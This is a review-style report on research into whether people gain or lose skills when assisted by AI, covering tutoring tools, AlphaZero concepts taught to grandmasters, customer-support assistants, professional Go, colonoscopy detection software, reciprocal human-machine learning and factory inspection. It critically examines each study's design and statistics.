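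The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the button. The trial covered 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils over about seven weeks in 2024. Pupils passed the short test for their lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the button and 62% of the time otherwise (p < 0.01). Pupils of the tutors the company had rated lowest gained the most, with their pass rate rising from 56% to 65%. End-of-year test scores did not improve significantly, but pupils often switched between tutors with and without the button, so the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement.

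Wang and colleagues also used software to classify the tutors' messages. Tutors with the button were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. Only about 3% of messages did this, so the change is small, roughly three more messages per thousand. These tutors were also about 10% less likely to use generic praise, which Wang and colleagues count as a low-quality strategy. Their example, "That's a good try!", is very close to the openings that raised the caring scores in the other experiment. Praise followed by a good question can be excellent teaching, and the expert's reply about the cookies began that way. But a score that rises with praise alone may not measure what helps pupils learn.

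### Why better lessons don't prove that tutors learned

Wang and colleagues say their tool builds tutors' skills while improving lessons. The trial supports only the second claim, because tutors had access to the tool throughout and its suggestions alone could explain their pupils' better results. The researchers leave the question of how well tutors retain the skills to future work.

The four-point gain is an average over all lessons by tutors who had the button, including lessons in which they never pressed it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it produced a gain of 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in about 29% of lessons (4/14). This estimate assumes that having the button made no difference in the other 71%. If tutors learned from it and taught better in those lessons too, 14 points would be too high.

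Comparing the lessons in which tutors didn't press the button with the control group's lessons wouldn't settle this. Tutors chose when to ask for help, perhaps when a pupil was struggling, so the remaining lessons may have been easier. A better test would remove the button from a random half of the tutors after several weeks and compare their pupils' results with those of pupils whose tutors had never had it. The tutors who lost the button might even teach worse than those who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well than those without it.

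The novices in Cho's experiment came closer to being tested without help, since they wrote their own replies to new mistakes. But they had read the guide only minutes earlier, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge measuring only short-term effects.

A written test might not reveal much either. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) reports on lessons that taught tutors three of the strategies recommended by Wang and colleagues. The lessons produced no significant gains, probably because average scores were already between 92% and 98%. Tutors who recognise a good reply in a quiz may still fail to think of one while tutoring a child.

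That skill may require practice with feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The learners did the work themselves, as they did with the more successful forms of help in the experiments on effort.

Tutors can also feel they are learning from an AI. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors supervised an AI that taught pupils, and came to see its messages as a source of expert teaching ideas. This evidence comes from interviews and from surveys of 17 tutors. The trial did not test the tutors' own teaching.

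### Rules and a curriculum for identifying insects

Some expertise is much easier to write down. *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (Sreedharan, Sikes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tutor for volunteers who monitor bees and other pollinators. Experts would list features that identify an insect, such as a wasp's "pinched waist", and the software would pick one that is visible in the learner's photograph, name it and point it out. An ordinary explanation might only highlight the middle of the insect's body or only give the term "pinched waist", and neither would help a beginner who doesn't know what a pinched waist is.

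The experts would also decide the lesson order. A volunteer would first learn to tell bees, wasps and flies apart, then to recognise a genus, then finer groups. A fixed order makes it much easier for software to estimate what a learner knows. Ten skills that could be mastered in any combination would allow 1,024 possible states of knowledge, but only 11 if each skill required the one before it. A real curriculum branches, so the number would fall in between.

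Sreedharan and colleagues had not built this tutor, so there are no results from learners. The tutor also depends on knowledge that is already explicit, since volunteer groups commonly teach these rules to new members. An inspector who can't say what makes a mark look wrong couldn't supply the list the tutor needs.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Experts can't list the concepts that only a model has learned. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without any human games, by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many familiar chess concepts can be read from its activations, the numbers its neural network computes for each position. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked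 for concepts that human players don't have.

The researchers first worked out where in AlphaZero's network to look for ideas missing from human play. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set's activations covered in each layer. In layer 19, near the end of the network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The extra directions could represent such ideas, but the count alone can't show that they are useful.

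Work on another model also suggests that it makes sense to search the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, written as a list of weights v. To find one, they started with a position on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero plans by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it judged worse, and looked for weights satisfying

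v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse continuations, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The concept is therefore something more strongly present throughout the better plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the method picks those with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which leaves most of them at zero. (The inequality also needs a small margin, or a list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy it.)

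Suppose a network had only three activations. Subtracting the worse continuation's activations from the better one's gives (1, 0, −1) after one move and (2, 0, 1) after two. Weighting these differences by (1, 0, 0) gives 1 and 2, which satisfies the condition both times. Weighting them by (0, 0, −1) gives 1 and −1, which fails after the second move.

### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

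Many directions found this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated good plans from bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

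Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on examples of a concept improved significantly more than those trained on random positions. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction v from a limited number of the main directions in human games, then from the same number in AlphaZero's games:

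novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between v and its closest reconstruction. If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they allowed, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

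Neither filter guarantees that a person can learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of the same program, so it might learn from examples that would mean nothing to a human player. A concept absent from a sample of human games may also be familiar to grandmasters who have rarely had a chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts. The players first tried four puzzles per concept alone, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, again alone. Nobody named or described the concepts, so the players had to learn from examples, as in machine teaching. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

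In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the defence around Black's king. As a result, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and have the better position instead of a losing one.

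| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four did better on the second test, which used new puzzles that they solved without help. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests, so the second set was probably not much easier, though with so few puzzles it could have been.

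The improvement is less certain than it appears from the paper's statistics. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the change on each concept was a whole number of puzzles, these results would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors. That would still be significant if the concepts were independent (p ≈ 0.02), but they are not fully independent, because each player contributed three or four.

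A larger uncertainty is what the players learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising answers, a grandmaster might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players already search for unusual ideas and are less easily influenced in this way. The players may also have warmed up, or picked up AlphaZero's general style without learning any particular concept.

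The test on student networks dealt with this problem by training some networks on random positions, but the human experiment had no such comparison. Half of the players could have studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. Alternatively, each player could have finished with puzzles on both taught and untaught concepts. Equal improvement on both would suggest that players had changed their general approach, whereas a larger gain on the taught concepts would be evidence that they had learned those concepts. The two sets of puzzles would need to be about equally difficult, which the players' scores before the lesson could help establish.

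Without that comparison, the study shows only that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often shortly after studying its choices. This makes it plausible that people can learn new concepts from a model, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It can't show how long the improvement lasted, whether it helped the players win games, or whether less skilled players could learn the same things. Chess is also an unusually safe subject for such teaching, because AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its surprising moves are sound, whereas a surprising diagnosis would need to be checked independently.

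## Records from workplaces, clinics and Go tournaments

The four grandmasters solved their last puzzles shortly after studying AlphaZero's moves, so their results don't show whether skilled people keep what they learn. Researchers can study this with records that companies, hospitals and tournament organisers already collect, which cover months or years of real work, including some done without help. But almost nobody in these records got access to AI at random, so any change in performance may have another cause.

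### Customer-support agents and the best agents' replies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses by online chat. Some agents got an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those by the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, but it didn't explain why a reply was good. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

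The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget limited the number of users. Members of the same team therefore got it in different months, which helps to separate its effect from other changes over time. The researchers estimated

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + γXᵢₜ + β · AIᵢₜ + error

where yᵢₜ is the number of problems agent i solved per hour in month t. The agent's usual level is αᵢ, δₜ covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as the tax season, and Xᵢₜ is the agent's time in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect. Suppose agents who get it in November go from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who are still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.3.

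Agents with the assistant solved an estimated 0.30 more problems an hour, a rise of 15%. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained almost nothing. New agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled agents worked no faster overall, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

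Managers decided who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already solving more problems than those who never got it (2.0 an hour against 1.7). Comparing each agent with their own past removes a constant difference like this, but not any effect of managers picking agents who were about to improve. Other statistical methods put the gain at between 0.22 and 0.58 problems an hour. All of these figures are for agents working with the assistant switched on, so we can't tell from them what the agents had learned.

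### What happened when the assistant failed

Occasionally the assistant stopped working for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle, and almost every chat went without suggestions. Agents could not prepare for such failures, so the outages were a natural test of how they worked without help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chat lengths during large outages with those from before agents had the assistant.

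They report that chats, which typically lasted about 42 minutes, were 15% to 25% shorter during outages, and conclude that agents had learned something lasting. The week-by-week estimates in the paper's appendix are less consistent, and the table gives simple averages of them.

| Weeks since the agent got the assistant | Change in chat length, assistant working | Change in chat length, during outages |
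|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −4.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes |
| 6–9 | −4.0 minutes | −7.4 minutes |
| 10–12 | −3.5 minutes | −3.0 minutes |

Only three of the 13 weekly estimates for outages are between 15% and 25%. The small change in the first six weeks fits with agents needing time to learn. Learning doesn't easily explain weeks 6 to 9, when agents were faster without the assistant. Reading suggestions takes time, but the chats may also have been different, a possibility Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise.

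Practice is another possible explanation. In the outage analysis, chats were already getting shorter before agents got the assistant. Nine or ten weeks before, they were about two minutes longer than in the last week without it. The analysis leaves out agents who never got the assistant, so it can't show how much the others would have improved without it.

Agents in the top third for following suggestions in their first month were clearly faster during later outages, while those in the bottom third mostly were not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. This is plausible, since an agent who never tries a more sympathetic reply can't find out that it works. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed the most had already been speeding up by three or four minutes over the nine or ten weeks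 before they saw any.

The test wasn't completely unaided either, because an outage could affect only some agents. The company also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so a shorter chat was not necessarily a better one. Still, agents who lost the assistant were generally no slower than before they had it. This is evidence against a large loss of skill, and some evidence that agents learned from the suggestions.

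### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The players made these moves without a program's help, in positions they had mostly never seen, and with their careers at stake.

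To score a move, the researchers asked KataGo, a program stronger than any person, what it would have played in the same position:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move gets a quality score of 97%. Shin and colleagues compared players with themselves over time and found that quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo and similar programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

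Players also began playing new sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their collection. This move should come later as the collection grows, because more sequences have already been played, but it came earlier after the programs appeared.

New moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, leaving a gap of only 0.09. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement in play.

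### Principles or memorised openings

Players could have improved by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in places where memorised moves would be of little use:

- Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, improved too.
- Quality rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games have left every sequence played before.
- Players responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.
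- Players still reached new positions earlier after the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the older games, so they weren't only repeating sequences that programs had found.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are less effective at ruling out that players memorised smaller patterns. A new board position can still contain a familiar arrangement of stones in one corner, for which a player has learned a good reply. Different programs also recommend different moves, so a move that KataGo would not choose may still have come from another program.

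The improvement was also limited to part of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, including moves from the later stages that the study of older games left out. Players improved in their first 50 moves but not between moves 51 and 140, where they trailed the program most. General principles would presumably help there too, unless close fighting depends more on calculating exact sequences. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with a program's suggestions.

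Closer agreement may have a downside. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as advancing knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. Diversity can fall even if players reach new positions sooner, because they may be combining fewer ideas in new ways.

### Seeing a program's moves and seeing its evaluations

The Korean records come closest to a test of explanation, because professionals got two kinds of information at different times. From March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's moves. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero appeared, followed by similar programs and study tools. These showed the estimated chance of winning after each possible move and the predicted sequence of moves that would follow. A player could, for example, enter a favourite move, see that it lowered the chance of winning by four percentage points, and look at the reply that exposed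 the problem.

The gap between the professionals' moves and the program's hardly changed between the two dates, but it narrowed markedly once players had Leela Zero and similar tools. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning, not just its moves.

However, the free programs offered more than reasoning. Players could now ask about any position, including their own mistakes, as often as they liked, whereas with AlphaGo they had only the records of its games. Players may also have needed more than the 19 months between the two dates to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. An ideal comparison would give one group a program that shows only its chosen move, and another group the same program with win rates and continuations.

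Professionals who were doing military service when the programs became available did not improve. This makes it less likely that a general change in the game improved everyone's play. But they presumably had less time for ordinary practice and fewer strong opponents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access to AI.

Cheating could also have made the recorded moves better. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online match. Her opening moves in that game lowered her win rate by an average of 1.0 percentage points relative to the program's choices, compared with 2.4 in her other games. But online tournaments became common only during the pandemic, and professionals had already improved by then.

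The Go records provide the longest-running evidence of a gain in unaided skill, at about four years. Players could keep studying with the programs between matches, so the records can't show how much of the gain would remain if they stopped.

### Polish endoscopists who found fewer growths without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer.

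*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

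The result is worrying because these doctors were experienced and the measure matters to patients. But other changes between two short periods can look like a loss of skill. The review lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk, they would find fewer adenomas in examinations without it, even if their skill had not changed.

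Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how large such a shift would have to be. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 56% of check-ups after earlier growths or cancer, and in 30% of examinations for symptoms. For the overall rate to fall by six percentage points, about 22 of every 100 patients would have to come in for symptoms instead of a check-up. That is a large shift, but smaller changes in several factors could together produce the same drop.

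A comparison group would have helped. Researchers could introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and, at every centre, pick random days when nobody uses it. Comparing those days across centres would show how regular use of the software affects unaided detection.

### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers planned for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each of the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

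| Phase | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With the software | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, their odds of finding a growth in the last phase were almost the same as before the software (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34). The figure of 36.3%, which implies that they kept more than half of the gain, is misleading because the average rose partly through doctors with higher rates doing more of the work. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates.

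The researchers found neither learning nor deskilling, but they could have missed a moderate effect. For the more experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using the software than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. The study also had no group that never used the software. In the less experienced group, the average examination in the last phase took place 17 months later than in the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

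Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less carefully when it is off, then search carefully again once they stop using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less while they used detection software. On this account, the Polish doctors temporarily changed how they searched but did not lose the ability to recognise an adenoma.

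The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors estimated the size of growths by eye and recorded only those of 5 mm or more, so that study could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. In a third study, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of using such software. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change. Three years of experience could also explain this improvement.

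### What separates gain from loss

| Record | Unaided work | What people saw | Change in unaided skill | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Chats during outages | Suggested replies and documents, without reasons | Shorter chats; quality unknown | Practice, or easier chats during outages |
| Professional Go (Shin and colleagues) | Official matches | Moves, then also win rates and continuations | Better moves early in the game | Other changes in how players study |
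| Polish colonoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues) | Examinations without AI during the months of its use | Boxes around suspected growths | Detection fell by six points | Different patients, or other changes over time |
| Norwegian colonoscopy (Pedersen and colleagues) | Examinations after the AI's removal | Boxes around suspected growths | No clear change | Practice hiding a loss; too few examinations |

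Whether people were given reasons doesn't fully explain why some gained skill and others lost it. The Go players could inspect a program's evaluations and seem to have learned the most, but the support agents may have learned from suggestions without reasons. A complete reply by an expert is a good example to learn from, much like the letters from which people learned to write better in the experiments on effort. A box around a growth gives a doctor far less to use on the next patient.

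People in these settings also have different amounts of time to study. A Go player can spend an evening studying one position and may not play a serious game until the following week. Support agents and endoscopists get help in the middle of a task, while a customer or patient waits.

Feedback may matter more than either. Go players find out who won, and can use a program to see where the advantage shifted. Support agents see within minutes how the customer responds. Endoscopists learn from laboratory tests of the tissue they remove whether a suspicious growth was an adenoma. But they don't usually find out what they missed, since a missed adenoma may become apparent only years later, if at all, so a doctor whose search becomes less thorough gets no immediate sign of it.

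Finally, the help replaced different parts of the work. The detection software took over some of the searching, which is the skill that the detection rate measures. Go players had to choose every move in a match themselves, so the programs never replaced that practice. The support agents were in between, because they ignored most suggestions and wrote their own replies. This fits the laboratory evidence that help does most harm when it replaces useful practice.

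These differences occur together, and three occupations are too few to separate their effects. None of the three bodies of evidence isolates the effect of explanation. Even in Go, players gained access to the programs and their evaluations at the same time.

None of these records includes active learning either. Customer support came closest to learning in both directions, because the developers periodically updated the assistant with new data, including the best agents' chats. But the company sent each chat to whichever agent was free, and the model never picked out cases where it needed an expert's answer. The best agents also followed its suggestions more often over time, so later versions could increasingly learn from replies an earlier version had written.

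## Systems built for learning in both directions: Fusion and factory inspection

The customer-support company trained its assistant on the best agents' chats, but nobody designed that arrangement to teach the agents. A few research groups have set out to build systems in which an expert and a model both improve through the same interaction. They call this reciprocal learning. One group built Fusion, a program that classifies messages from online forums. Another worked with manufacturers on visual inspection, including the inspection of shaver logos, this report's running example.

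### A study partner instead of a teacher

Fusion's designers started from a situation in which neither side has the correct rule, whereas machine teaching assumes that one side already does. In *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023) base their approach on Jörg's theory of reciprocal learning in pairs and on Havruta, a Jewish tradition in which two people study together, typically by reading a text, offering interpretations and challenging each other's.

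One reason to pair an expert with a classifier is that each has something the other lacks. Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues (2021), in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that experts can't keep up with the volume and speed of online messages, while classifiers often miss the context needed to decide correctly. Over the longer term, pairing can also keep the expert learning, which *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) treats as a condition for keeping people in control of critical systems in volatile environments. Hackers change their methods and slang, so an analyst who stopped reading their messages would soon be unable to tell whether the classifier was still right.

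The comparison with a study partner has limits. A classifier can supply only what its explanation method produces, such as a list of influential words, while a partner can explain an interpretation, follow an objection and admit to guessing. Two people studying a text can also check their interpretation against it, but an analyst may never find out whether a professional hacker really wrote a message.

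### One message through Fusion

*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of learning cycles in which the expert and the classifier exchange feedback about how to classify messages, and each then adjusts its "knowledge representation". The classifier's representation is the patterns it uses to assign labels, and the expert's is their understanding of the categories, which researchers can study only once the expert has put it into words or drawn it.

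Suppose a forum user offers access to a company's network and insists on payment through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. The expert labels the author an amateur because the message names no tools or techniques, but the classifier labels the author a professional, mainly because of the word "escrow". The expert may then decide that only people who trade regularly bother with escrow, change the label and look out for this sign in future. Or the expert may know that beginners have started copying the word from established sellers, keep the original label and mark "escrow" as a poor clue. The classifier then learns from the final label and the feedback.

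Most active learning treats the expert's label as correct, but in a reciprocal system the label is provisional, and either the expert or the model may have to revise it.

That makes it harder to tell whether anyone has learned, because two partners can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose an expert labels 80 of 100 messages correctly, a classifier labels 70 correctly, and they disagree about 30. With two possible labels, the expert must be right about 20 of those 30 and the classifier about the other 10. They are both wrong about 10 of the remaining 70. The table shows what happens if they discuss every disagreement until they agree.

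| How they settle disagreements | Expert's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| The expert's label always stands | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| The classifier's label always stands | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| The correct label always wins | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Agreement reaches 100% in all three cases, but the expert improves in only one and gets worse in another. Even the best discussion can't raise accuracy above 90%, because nothing prompts the partners to discuss the ten messages that both got wrong. Researchers need correct answers from another source to know which row describes a real pair.

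### Two forums, then two experts and 6,651 messages

The team developed Fusion while using it on two real problems, finding messages about drug trafficking and finding messages about hacker attacks. Zagalsky and colleagues report that experts clearly improved the classifier's performance over time, and that both the experts and the classifier developed their "conceptualization", or knowledge of how to classify the messages. In the final stage, Te'eni and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much the people and the machine learned over eight cycles.

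Both papers use design-science research, a method in which researchers build something, try it on a real problem and use what they learn to improve it. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it complicates the evidence from the case studies. If the program changes while people are using it, later results may be better because of a new screen or function, even if neither the expert nor the classifier has learned much from the other. The experiments over eight cycles are better suited to detecting learning, but experts may also improve over those cycles through practice. Separating the effect of practice from that of the classifier's feedback would require other experts to classify the same messages without the feedback.

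*Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te’eni and colleagues, 2025), a later case study, gives more detail about the experts. Two cybersecurity experts classified 6,651 messages from an online hackers' forum with the help of reciprocal-learning software, to distinguish professional hackers from amateurs. Detection became more accurate over time, and the researchers concluded from the experts' concept maps that their understanding had improved too.

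A concept map is a diagram that links ideas with labelled lines. In this study, it described professional hackers by their capabilities, intent and behaviour. Such a map can record changes that a test score would miss. For example, it can show an expert beginning to separate what hackers can do from what they intend to do, which is a useful distinction even if it changes few of the expert's labels at first.

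However, a more detailed map isn't necessarily more accurate. An expert could add a box for "uses escrow", draw a line from it to "professional", and be wrong about the connection. The map may also reflect what the expert can put into words more than what they can do. A good test would be to give the new map to another analyst and see whether it helps them classify new messages correctly.

The classifier also may not have caused the change. The two experts were using qualitative data analysis, in which a researcher reads closely, labels passages and groups the labels into broader themes. This method is designed to develop concepts, so anyone who applied it to thousands of messages would probably end up with a richer map, even without a classifier.

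A related article, *A hybrid mixed methods design of qualitative enhancement and reciprocal feedback loop*, suggests a way to separate the two. Silverman, Te’eni and colleagues divide the work into a preliminary qualitative phase, automated classification and a reciprocal phase. If experts drew one map at the end of the first phase and another at the end of the third, the difference between the maps would at least exclude what they had learned from the initial reading. Zagalsky and colleagues say that capturing and representing knowledge that people and machines have gained together is a challenge.

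### How much of an expert's time to spend

Reciprocal learning uses expert time on messages that the classifier might handle well enough alone. A company that assigned each task to whichever side performed better would eventually give most tasks to the classifier, and the expert would lose the practice needed to check its work. *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* therefore argues that performance can no longer be the only criterion for dividing the work. Its procedure is to decide first how much autonomy the machine should have, then assign tasks dynamically.

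*Optimizing Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning Decisions* (Fruchter, 2025) presents a mathematical model that includes the cost of keeping the expert involved. In the model, people and machines can each learn independently or from each other. Learning adds to knowledge, which makes decisions more accurate by an amount that depends on how complex the knowledge is, how well the system can explain it and how quickly it decays. The model identifies the allocation of effort that best balances accuracy and cost, and the point at which further learning is no longer worth the expense.

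A simplified example shows why such a point exists. Suppose a pair starts at 80% accuracy and can reach at most 95%, and each session closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first session adds 3 percentage points, the second 2.4 and the third 1.9. If a session is worthwhile only when it adds more than one point, the pair should stop after five, because the sixth would add only 0.98. But if the expert's knowledge fades or the hackers change their methods, accuracy will fall and sessions will become worthwhile again.

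Fruchter's model assumes that reciprocal learning produces knowledge, so it can't be evidence for that claim. But it shows which quantities a field study would have to measure to establish that reciprocal learning is worthwhile, including how much accuracy a session adds and how fast the gain disappears.

### Shavers, toothbrushes and air vents

STAR, a research project funded by the European Union, applied active learning and explanation to factory inspection. Philips supplied images of three products from its plant in Drachten, the Netherlands: the logos on shavers, the decorative caps at the centre of shaving heads, and the shafts that drive toothbrush heads. Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese manufacturer, supplied images of car air vents. The vents required four checks, such as whether the plastic link that holds the slats together was present.

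The factory wanted to speed up the inspection of shaver logos. *Streaming Machine Learning and Online Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection* (2021) reports that workers handled and inspected every product by hand. Experts cited in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) estimated that full automation would speed up the process by more than 40%. Most of that benefit would presumably come from inspectors looking at fewer parts, which would also give them less practice.

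*Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) compared three active learning approaches and five machine-learning algorithms on images from Philips. Active learning reduced the labelling work without making the models less accurate. In the project's overview, Rožanec and colleagues add that the reduction depended on the product, the selection strategy and the pool of unlabelled images.

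A selection rule saves more labelling when defects are rare in the pool. Suppose a model needs 50 examples of defective prints. If one print in 50 is defective, an inspector choosing prints at random would have to label about 2,500 to find them. With a rule that picks a defective print one time in five, the inspector would have to label only 250. But if half the prints in the pool are defective, random choice needs about 100 labels, and even a perfect rule would still need 50.

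Philips provided 3,518 labeled shaver images. Researchers can run active learning on data like these without an inspector by revealing the stored label for each image the algorithm selects.

### Two kinds of anomaly map

The project's overview describes two ways to produce the anomaly maps that inspectors would receive with doubtful parts. An explanation method can highlight the region that influenced the classifier's prediction. An unsupervised model, which learns without defect labels, can mark places where a part looks unusual.

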